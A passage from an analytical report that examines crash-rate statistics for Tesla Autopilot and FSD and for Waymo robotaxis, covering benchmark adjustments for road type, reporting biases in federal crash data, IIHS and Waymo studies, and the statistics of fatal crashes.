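With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine is the backup. The machine's monitoring doesn't lapse while it waits, and the person still has to steer, which gives them a reason to watch the road. Most drivers leave the feature on all the time, so comparing equipped and unequipped cars captures nearly all of its effect.

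Cars with a Level 2 system usually have automatic emergency braking too. Anyone who compares them with cars that have neither will credit the Level 2 system with preventing crashes that emergency braking prevented. Tesla's figures have the same problem.

### Goodall's adjustment for roads and drivers

Since 2018, Tesla has published separate crash rates for driving with and without its automation. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) analysed eleven quarterly reports, from the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2021. Teslas on Autopilot crashed 43 percent less per mile on average than Teslas driven by hand with active safety features such as emergency braking. Goodall estimated how much of this difference was due to the roads the cars were driven on.

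Tesla had not published mileage by road type, so Goodall took it from the MIT recordings that Fridman's team had used. In those recordings, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways and took the relative crash risk from a large national study that filmed drivers in their own cars. In that study, crashes serious enough for a police report were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

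In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported the equivalent of 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. If *f* is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, its rate elsewhere is 2.01*f*, and

0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9

This gives about 22.3 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Goodall weighted the two rates by the shares of American driving done on freeways (28 percent) and off them (72 percent), which raised Autopilot's overall rate to 38.6. The same calculation barely changed the manual rate, from 48.8 to 49.5, because Tesla owners driving manually already used a fairly typical mix of roads. After the adjustment, Autopilot's crash rate that quarter was 22 percent lower than the manual rate, instead of 51 percent lower.

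Over all eleven quarters, Autopilot's crash rate averaged 43 percent below the manual rate before adjustment and 10 percent below it after. In individual quarters, the adjusted Autopilot rate ranged from 32 percent below the manual rate to 9 percent above it.

Goodall made a separate adjustment for age. Drivers under 25 crash most, and they made up fewer than 1 percent of the 424 Tesla owners in a survey, compared with 12 percent of licensed American drivers. Adjusting to the national age mix raised the estimated crash rates of Tesla drivers by about 11 percent. Goodall applied this correction to both Autopilot and manual driving, so it affects comparisons of Teslas with the general public but not comparisons of Autopilot with manual driving.

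The remaining 10 percent depends heavily on the figure of 2.01. Goodall chose police-reportable crashes as the closest match to Tesla's definition, but Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed. In the national study, airbag crashes were slightly more frequent per mile on freeways than off them. Using that ratio instead would give Autopilot an advantage of about 47 percent. But in Tesla's own data for 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety had airbag-type crashes about 3.5 times as often off highways as on them. Using this ratio would make Autopilot about a third worse than manual driving. Tesla classifies roads differently from Goodall, so neither alternative is a reliable estimate, but they show that the old Autopilot data can't establish whether the automation helped or harmed.

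Lennox and colleagues applied Goodall's method to newer Tesla reports and found that Autopilot's crash rate on highways was consistently below the estimated manual rate, and that the gap grew over time. Their result depends on the same kind of borrowed ratio. Goodall also noted that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier than staying in lane, so even a perfect correction for road type would leave Autopilot with easier driving.

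### How Tesla counts FSD crashes

Tesla now publishes separate figures for FSD (Supervised) every quarter. In October 2026 it reported 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles over twelve months in North America, or one every 6.0 million miles, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. Tesla estimated the US average at one every 660,000 miles and advertised nine times fewer major collisions. Manually driven Teslas with active safety had one every 2.03 million miles, about three times FSD's rate.

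A major collision sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. A minor collision sets off no such restraint but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts these collisions regardless of who was at fault, and attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

The US average is a rougher number. Tesla divides national mileage by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that many cars are towed without an airbag going off, so Tesla is comparing a broad category of crashes for the public with a narrower one for itself. Tesla notes that many crashes are never reported to the police, which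 creates an error in the other direction. Federal data have no matching split between highways and other roads, so Tesla splits the national figure in the same proportions as crashes in its own manually driven fleet.

### The same FSD crashes against four comparators

Tesla gave European regulators more detailed figures when it sought approval for FSD. Its *Article 39*, named after the European rule under which Tesla applied, lists major collisions and miles driven in North America from January to October 2025, separately for highways and three classes of smaller road. Cars using FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, and 240 of those collisions happened off highways.

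The table shows FSD's distance between collisions divided by that of each comparator. The US averages come from the public report of November 2025, as quoted by Koopman and in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025).

| Driving | Miles per major collision off highways | FSD's advantage off highways | Miles per major collision on all roads | FSD's advantage on all roads |
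|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas on FSD | 2.94 million | – | 5.01 million | – |
| Tesla's US average | 505,000 | 5.8 times | 699,000 | 7.2 times |
| Older Teslas without active safety, by hand | 629,000 | 4.7 times | 850,000 | 5.9 times |
| Teslas with active safety, by hand | 1.33 million | 2.2 times | 1.97 million | 2.5 times |
| The same cars, adjusted to FSD's mix of roads | 1.42 million | 2.1 times | 2.54 million | 2.0 times |

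The last row uses Goodall's idea without the borrowed ratio, because Tesla gives a manual crash rate for each class of road. At those rates, people driving by hand would have had about 752 major collisions in total if they had covered the same miles as FSD on each class, just under twice FSD's 382. Koopman made the same point about highways with the November figures. FSD's 8.9 million miles per major collision is 5.9 times the US average of 1.5 million but only 1.8 times the 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety.

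For someone deciding whether to turn on FSD in their modern Tesla, the relevant comparison is with the same kind of car driven by hand. The US average is the wrong comparison because it reflects cars that are more than 12 years old on average, many without emergency braking. Even the older Teslas, which have no active safety features and were not using FSD, went further between major collisions than Tesla's figure for the US average. Part of FSD's advertised advantage must therefore come from the owners, where they drive or how Tesla counts.

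### What could explain the remaining twofold difference

FSD's major collision rate was 40 to 69 percent lower than the manual rate on every class of road. All four differences were statistically significant, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them.

But the two groups may not have faced the same conditions. Tesla told the regulators that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving. It said its comparisons should be read as associations and "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". On its public page, Tesla calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable", a much stronger claim than its analysis supports.

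Drivers can unintentionally leave the easier miles to FSD. Suppose a driver sees a confusing junction ahead, takes over, and crashes ten seconds later. Tesla would not count the crash against FSD, and would presumably count it as manual driving, which would distort both crash rates. Koopman prefers the 30-second window in the federal reporting order, which would include more crashes in which FSD played a part, but also some in which the driver had been driving normally for half a minute. Koopman also says that FSD reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, which leaves the person to drive when it is hardest to see.

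The drivers and cars in the two groups may also differ. Owners who pay for FSD may be older or more careful than those who don't. The figures given to the regulators include FSD driving only in cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group seems to include older cars as well.

Such differences could be large enough to account for a factor of two, but no published data show whether they are. Manually driven Teslas had almost five times as many major collisions per mile on local roads as on highways. If road type makes that much difference, weather, darkness and traffic could also make a large difference on roads of the same type.

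Koopman concludes that nothing useful follows from Tesla's report, and that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. Some of his objections apply mainly to the comparison with the public. Crashes that destroy the car's transmitter, for instance, are missing from Tesla's figures for both manual driving and FSD. His conclusion is also a little too sweeping, because FSD's true crash rate could be several times that of manual driving only if FSD had done a very large share of the easy driving. The data make so high a rate unlikely, but they don't establish that FSD is safer than manual driving.

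Newer figures are more favourable to FSD but have the same weakness. FSD's threefold advantage over manual driving in October 2026 falls to roughly 2.6-fold after a crude adjustment for highway use, assuming the manual fleet's habits and relative risks have not changed since 2025. Major collisions in manual driving with active safety became more frequent, rising from one every 2.2 million miles in the February 2026 update, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, to one every 2.03 million in October. This may be because owners now use FSD for more of their easy driving, so the miles they drive manually are harder on average.

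In Europe, Tesla claims that the collision rate is 4.1 times lower with FSD than in manual driving, based on 12 collisions with FSD and 627 without it, according to EVWire. Adjusting for the larger share of FSD driving on highways reduces the ratio to about 3.4. With only 12 FSD collisions, chance alone could put the adjusted ratio anywhere from roughly 1.9 to 6.5. In Australia and New Zealand, techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* reports 40 percent fewer collisions with FSD than in manual driving, but does not separate highways from other roads. Harsh braking fell by 90 percent, far more than collisions did, so smoother driving is a poor guide to how many crashes the system prevents.

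techAU treats a discount from the insurer Zurich for Australian drivers who use FSD as confirmation that it is safer. An insurer can profit from such a discount even if the software prevents no crashes, as long as the people who use it are safer drivers.

### Why federal crash counts are not rates

The Standing General Order can't provide an independent check on Tesla's crash rates because it doesn't collect mileage. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such data are useful for spotting incidents but unsuitable for ranking systems. The crash counts are also uncertain, because reports may be incomplete or unverified, and several can describe the same crash.

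Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about, and a company that misses crashes looks safer because it reports fewer. Teslas transmit crash data automatically, while some other makers have depended on customers' claims, as Streetsblog California's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022) explained when NHTSA first released the data. Tesla accounts for 85 percent of Level 2 reports, according to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*. Much of that share may reflect the size of its fleet and the quality of its reporting.

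Artvoice also reports that Tesla has redacted the crash description in 99.9 percent of its 3,763 reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Without the descriptions, outsiders can't separate Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes or tell which software version was running. Koopman says no other company redacts so much. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla has reported its crashes properly.

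In June 2025, NHTSA lengthened the deadline for reporting serious crashes and stopped requiring a report on a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing. A fall in total reports after that date could therefore come from the new rules. Crashes that set off an airbag had to be reported both before and after the change, so they are a better basis for comparing years.

### More airbag crashes and more miles in 2026

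*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 950 reported airbag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance in NHTSA's data for January to September 2026, about 171 percent more than a year earlier. The newsletter, which is critical of Tesla, argued that crashes had grown faster than miles driven.

FSD mileage grew almost as fast, rising 160 percent from about 3.65 billion miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 9.48 billion in its October 2026 report. Motorhead also noted that the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent between those reports. With these shares, crashes can be compared with miles for each kind of road.

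| Roads | Reported airbag crashes, January–September 2026 | Increase in crashes on a year earlier | Increase in FSD miles between the two Tesla reports | Implied change in crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 536 | 160% | about 135% | up about 11% |
| Other roads | 414 | 186% | about 203% | down about 6% |
| All | 950 | 171% | 160% | up about 4% |

These changes per mile are too small to interpret, because the crash and mileage figures cover different months and the crash reports include Autopilot while the mileage is for FSD alone. By Tesla's own count, major collisions rose from 715 to 1,579 between the two reports, but mileage rose faster, so the rate per mile fell by about 15 percent. The record number of crash reports in 2026 therefore mostly reflects greater use of FSD. More people are in crashes with the system on, even if each mile is no more dangerous.

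### The driver's share of the result

All of these rates measure the driver and the automation together. In its submission to regulators, Tesla attributes FSD's safety partly to the driver's ability to take over and to the system that monitors the driver.

Teslas using FSD with a supervising driver had about one major collision every 5 million miles in 2025. Suppose for simplicity that drivers caused none of these by intervening wrongly. If drivers prevented 98 percent of the crashes that the automation would have had alone, removing them would multiply the crash rate by 50, to one every 100,000 miles. If they prevented half, removing them would only double the rate, to one every 2.5 million miles. Tesla's published rates are consistent with both cases.

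Tesla offers some evidence that its drivers pay attention. Only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes on FSD came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver-monitoring system. But the absence of a warning is weak evidence of attention, as the Ford crash in San Antonio showed. Tesla also found that people checked their mirrors, side windows or screen at least as often before lane changes on FSD as when driving by hand. However, those people were mostly Tesla's own test drivers in Europe, whose job was to watch the car.

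Counting takeovers would not show how many crashes drivers prevented, because drivers also take over when they are impatient or want a different route. Researchers would have to work out what the car would have done without each takeover. Tesla has the sensor recordings needed for this analysis, but its published collision rates include no such estimate.

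## Crash rates of driverless robotaxis

A robotaxi has nobody on board to take over, so its crash rate reflects the automation alone, apart from occasional advice from remote staff. Comparing that rate with the crash rate of ordinary drivers means comparing *m* with *h* in the earlier algebra. Nearly all the evidence is about Waymo, because other American operators publish few or no mileage figures.

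### How IIHS reduced 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The most independent study comes from IIHS, which insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from the reports that companies filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. The order then covered almost any physical contact, and one company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The researchers had to discard such trivial incidents before comparing the rest with police records.

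| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on Level 4 vehicles | – | 1,692 |
| Merge repeated reports of the same incident | 715 | 977 |
| Drop incidents off public roads, incidents that were not crashes, and cars that a person was driving | 239 | 738 |
| Drop incidents with too little description | 2 | 736 |
| Drop crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police | 577 | 159 |
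| Drop companies other than Waymo, for lack of mileage | 70 | 89 |
| Drop Waymo cars under human supervision | 25 | 64 |

Many of the repeated reports came from pairs of companies. General Motors and its robotaxi company Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, both filed a report on every Cruise incident. The incidents that were not crashes included cars running over small debris and a parking gate coming down on a car. The researchers still counted the automation as driving if a human supervisor took over at the last moment to avoid a collision.

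The largest cut in the number of crashes required judgement. Three researchers read the company's description of each of the 736 crashes and applied the reasonable-person test as if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. They considered the impact, the damage, the injuries and the likely reason for any tow. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they settled them. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. They counted both groups, 22 percent of the total, which gives the robotaxis a higher crash rate than counting only the "yes" cases would. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data and found them in 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 percent of the rest.

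The researchers excluded 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor, but their result would hold even if they misjudged many of them. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over its mileage. For Waymo's rate to be that high, the researchers would need to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308. Counting all 308 would give Waymo about 7.4 crashes per million miles, compared with the police-reported human rate of 4.06. But drivers report fewer than half of their crashes, so the human rate including unreported crashes is probably above 8.

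### Results by city

For the human benchmark, Teoh and colleagues took police-reported crashes in the urban areas where Waymo operated and divided them by federal mileage estimates for the same areas. They left out interstates and freeways, which driverless Waymos did not use at the time.

| City | Driverless Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
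|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Austin contributes almost nothing to the result, since average drivers would also have had about two crashes over the same distance. The Phoenix figure may slightly overstate Waymo's advantage, because Arizona drivers must report damage above $300, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000. The overall human rate also reflects where people drive rather than where Waymo does. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's miles in each city lowers the expected crashes from 203 to about 192, and the reduction from 68 percent to 67.

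Waymo's injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49. The Waymo rate is based on 14 crashes. Seven others involved injuries of unknown severity, or possibly no injuries. If all seven had hurt someone, the reduction would be about 72 percent.

The study is not completely independent of Waymo. The mileage data comes from the company, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such comparisons.

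### Waymo's studies and the insurance claims

Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* that Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes over its first 7.1 million driverless miles was 55 percent below the human benchmark. The later *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and sorts the crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. Intersection collisions with a reported injury were 96 percent less frequent than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent, and those that set off an airbag were 91 percent less frequent. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists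 were also significantly less frequent, and no type of crash was significantly more common.

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which demand payment for damage or injury that the vehicle caused. These claims measure responsibility better than crash counts do, because a car that another driver hits at a red light seldom produces one. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles, respectively 88 and 92 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. The percentages imply about 75 and 25 claims for human drivers over the same distance. Two injury claims is a small sample, but chance would hardly ever produce so few if 25 were expected. A more serious weakness is that people can file injury claims long after a crash, so the count may be missing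 some from the most recent miles.

Waymo's running totals are the largest body of evidence and the least independent. Through June 2026, Waymo reported 271.3 million driverless miles, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average drivers in the same places, 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Through December 2025, after 170.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's reported reductions were 82, 83 and 92 percent, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions barely changed over the additional 100 million miles, some of which were in new areas.

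The 95 percent figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms its severity, and lists the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so the true number of crashes may be slightly higher.

The latest totals also show where the reduction comes from.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from average drivers over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Reduction |
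|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes fell least and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A driver has few ways to avoid being hit from behind. In Teoh and colleagues' data on two-vehicle rear-end crashes, driverless Waymos ran into the car ahead twice, and other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times. Waymos' rate of striking the car ahead was 91 percent lower than that of human drivers, and their rate of being struck from behind was 40 percent lower, though the second difference could be due to chance.

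### Matching the benchmark to the route

A city-wide human crash rate would be a poor match for a fleet that mostly drives downtown, so Waymo adjusts its benchmark for where its cars drive. It starts with police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties it serves, excluding freeways. It then divides each county into small areas and weights each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. For example, suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs. The city-wide rate is 2.4 if residents do a tenth of their driving downtown, but the benchmark for robotaxis that do half of their driving there is 4.

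To compare robotaxis fairly with human drivers, Waymo also counts crashed vehicles for both groups. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles, whereas a collision between a robotaxi and a human driver involves only one vehicle from the robotaxi fleet. National figures for 2022 give 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the crash rate as the benchmark would make robotaxis look much worse.

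Waymo adjusts the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. It does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark falls to about 4.6, which is still more than three times as high. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, removing the correction lowers Waymo's benchmarks to about 1.3 and 1.7, almost exactly what Teoh and colleagues found. The gap in San Francisco is probably due to Teoh and colleagues using the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city. The 35 percent reduction they found may therefore understate Waymo's advantage in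 San Francisco, while Waymo's figure of 90 percent fewer injury crashes there depends heavily on the weighting.

Waymo's injury rate is 55 percent below the human benchmark even in a comparison deliberately tilted against Waymo. The comparison uses Waymo's own rate of 0.67 per million miles, which includes minor complaints, and Teoh and colleagues' lower benchmark of 1.49, which omits injuries that drivers didn't report. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but Waymo's rate is lower than any plausible benchmark.

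Some differences in driving conditions remain. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Slow streets have more junctions, parked cars and pedestrians per mile, and manually driven Teslas crashed far more often on local roads than on highways, so slow streets are not simply easier to drive on. But collisions on them are less violent, so the difference in speed limits is more likely to distort comparisons of serious injuries and deaths than of all crashes.

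Differences in time of day may make Waymo look worse in comparisons with human drivers. Drivers crash more often late at night, and 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Neither Waymo nor IIHS could adjust for this, because the official mileage figures do not separate day from night.

### What robotaxi crashes look like

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the kinds of crashes automated vehicles have rather than their crash rate, which would have required scarce mileage figures. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written descriptions into the federal crash types, and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The incidents came from every company that files reports, though most of the driverless ones were Waymo's.

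Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 23 to 46 percent of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19 to 56 percent. A share can fall because other crashes become more common, so these figures alone do not show that robotaxis are safer. But they are consistent with the crash rates, which fell more for intersection and single-vehicle crashes than for all crashes combined.

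The finding on left turns is less certain than the finding on single-vehicle crashes. Jang could check the model's coding of single-vehicle crashes against other fields in the reports, and the coding errors had made the difference look smaller than it was. But the reports have no field to confirm which crashes involved a turn across traffic.

In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck driverless vehicles about eight times as often as driverless vehicles struck them. Human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. Abrupt braking by robotaxis could also produce the eight-to-one ratio, by causing other drivers to hit them. Jang found no sign of this, since robotaxis were not unusually likely to be stationary when hit from behind, but a car that brakes sharply may still be moving at impact. Teoh and colleagues' crash rates are better evidence. If robotaxis provoked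 many rear-end crashes, other drivers should hit them more often per mile than they hit ordinary cars, but they appear to hit them less often.

Towing is one of three features of the federal data that can mislead researchers. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even after a knock to a sensor. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, backing collisions appeared ten times as common among robotaxis as among human drivers. No backing collisions remained in the sample when Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle.

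Empty cars also distort comparisons of injuries. About half of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board, so nobody in the robotaxi could be hurt. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was injured in 44 percent of those with passengers in the robotaxi and 14 percent of those without. The figure for human drivers was 66 percent. Jang calculated that empty vehicles explain about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity. If the same pattern holds for the IIHS sample, Waymo's 81 percent advantage in injury crashes would fall to roughly 71 percent with a passenger in every car.

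Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole drop in injury crashes. An empty robotaxi is as dangerous as a full one to people in other vehicles and on the pavement. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless robotaxis add enough empty cars to increase total traffic.

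The third trap is the field that records who was operating the vehicle. Waymo enters "none" for a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator, even though its cars also had nobody in them. A researcher who searches for "none" gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, and may mistake this for a finding about the whole industry. The field also does not distinguish remote assistance from remote driving.

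### Evidence that comes from the company

Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash reports, and it has a strong commercial interest in a low crash rate. Another robotaxi company, Cruise, has misled regulators about a crash. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise later signed a consent order with NHTSA over its failure to report the crash fully.

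Errors in Waymo's data could explain its lower crash rate only if they were large. Its 64 crashes would match the human rate only if it had driven about 16 million miles between 2021 and 2024 instead of 50 million. Serious crashes are also hard to conceal, because they usually involve another driver, an insurer or the police. Waymo publishes the identification number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can compare its totals with the federal files.

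The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 reports of driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, so the count is close to the number expected from its published crash rates.

The companies' descriptions of their crashes are a bigger concern than whether they report them. They redacted part of nearly every description that IIHS used, and some descriptions entirely. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, but the language model identified it as such from the companies' accounts in only 7. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end ratio. Teoh and colleagues had to identify the striking vehicle from the descriptions, so they may have missed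 some crashes in which a Waymo hit somebody else. This would not change the total number of crashes.

Waymo's comparison may also miss crashes that a robotaxi causes without touching anyone, because it includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Understanding AI describes an SUV that entered a freeway, tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Leaving out such crashes is fair in one sense, because police data also leave out cars that nobody hit. But if robotaxis hesitate or stop in awkward places more often than people do, the comparison would miss the extra crashes around them.

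Such checks may become harder for outsiders as the fleets grow. About two-thirds of the incidents in Jang's full collection happened after 2024, and Teoh and colleagues consider it unsustainable to keep reading descriptions by hand. A language model is faster but assigned the correct crash type only 74 percent of the time. The June 2025 change to the order will at least remove many trivial reports. Teoh and colleagues also want every operator to report its mileage each month, by city and by whether a human supervised.

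### Average drivers and one operator

The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, asleep, looking at a phone or in old cars. Beating that average is a lower standard than matching a sober, attentive driver in a modern car.

Swiss Re's study also compared Waymo with drivers of models from 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than these drivers, Waymo (2024) reported. These reductions are only two points smaller than those against all drivers, so Waymo's newer cars account for little of the difference.

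Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's rate in the IIHS study, they would need to crash about a third as often as the average driver, and some people surely do. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate, and the right one depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce crashes should use the average driver, since robotaxis replace drunk and tired drivers as well as good ones. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs the comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

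The evidence also comes from one company, Waymo. In San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). That comparison used only about 750,000 Cruise miles and a million Waymo miles, and it included minor contacts. IIHS judged 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough for a police report but could not calculate a rate without the mileage. Cruise's record suggests that Waymo's may not be typical of driverless cars. Waymo also combines all its software versions in one total, which would be slow to show a recent improvement or deterioration.

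Within those limits, the studies support the claim that one carefully engineered system, Waymo's, crashes less than the average driver on the city streets where the company allows it to operate. In the earlier algebra, *m* is lower than *h* for Waymo. None of these studies compares Waymo's cars with the same cars under a safety driver, so they don't show whether a human backup would make the fleet safer.

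### Too few miles to settle deaths

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to study them. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 50 million miles would be in 1.1 fatal crashes on average. Waymo had none in the IIHS study period, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have none about one time in three.

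Driverless Waymos appear to have been in two fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Average drivers would have been in about six over the same distance. One of the two crashes happened in San Francisco in January 2025, and NBC Bay Area reported that it was the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car. The other happened in Tempe that September. According to Boing Boing (2025), a Waymo spokesperson said that an empty car had slowed for a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind, and that less than a second later another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove off.

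A third death came after the June cut-off. Police in Dallas said a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm also counts three fatal crashes through August 2026 and describes their causes as unproven.

If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, it would have two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance about 6 percent of the time. This suggests that Waymo's rate is lower, but it falls short of the usual standard of proof. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate from a small fraction of the human rate to about 20 percent above it. The benchmark may also be too high, because it includes fast roads that Waymo seldom used. If the expected number of fatal crashes were four instead of six, a fleet no safer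 than average would have two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time.

Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to report deaths separately. It offers indirect evidence from the 95 percent reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death, and from a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The simulation supports the idea that driverless cars would prevent many deaths by avoiding speeding and drunk driving, but Waymo designed and ran it.

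Deaths may still fall by less than serious injuries. According to the accounts above, other people's driving set off the crashes in Tempe and Dallas, and a robotaxi has only a limited ability to prevent such crashes. If Waymo's true fatal crash rate were half the human rate, the company would need to drive about 540 million miles before a typical count of fatal crashes was low enough to rule out luck at the usual 5 percent level. At its early 2026 pace, it would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

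## Comparing supervised and driverless operation directly

Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than average drivers, but they might crash even less often with a human backup. Testing this requires comparing the crash rates of the same automation with and without one. Waymo and Tesla have each run robotaxis both ways, but they also improved their software and moved into new areas between the two phases, so a simple before-and-after comparison can give the wrong answer.

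### Removing the human while improving the machine

In the earlier algebra, a supervised car crashes at the rate *m*(1 − *c*) + *e* and a driverless one at the rate *m*. Removing the human without changing the automation therefore reduces crashes only if *e* is greater than *mc*.

In the earlier example, the automation alone would crash 10 times per million miles and the backup cut that to 2.5, so removing the backup would quadruple the crash rate. The car would crash less without the backup only if the backup caused more than 8 crashes per million miles or prevented fewer than one in twenty of the automation's crashes.

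A sensible company would improve such a system's automation before going driverless, perhaps until it crashed only 1.5 times per million miles by itself.

| System | Crashes per million miles if left alone | Share the backup prevents | Crashes the backup causes | Rate with a human | Rate without a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 80% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Redesigned, equally good backup | 1.5 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
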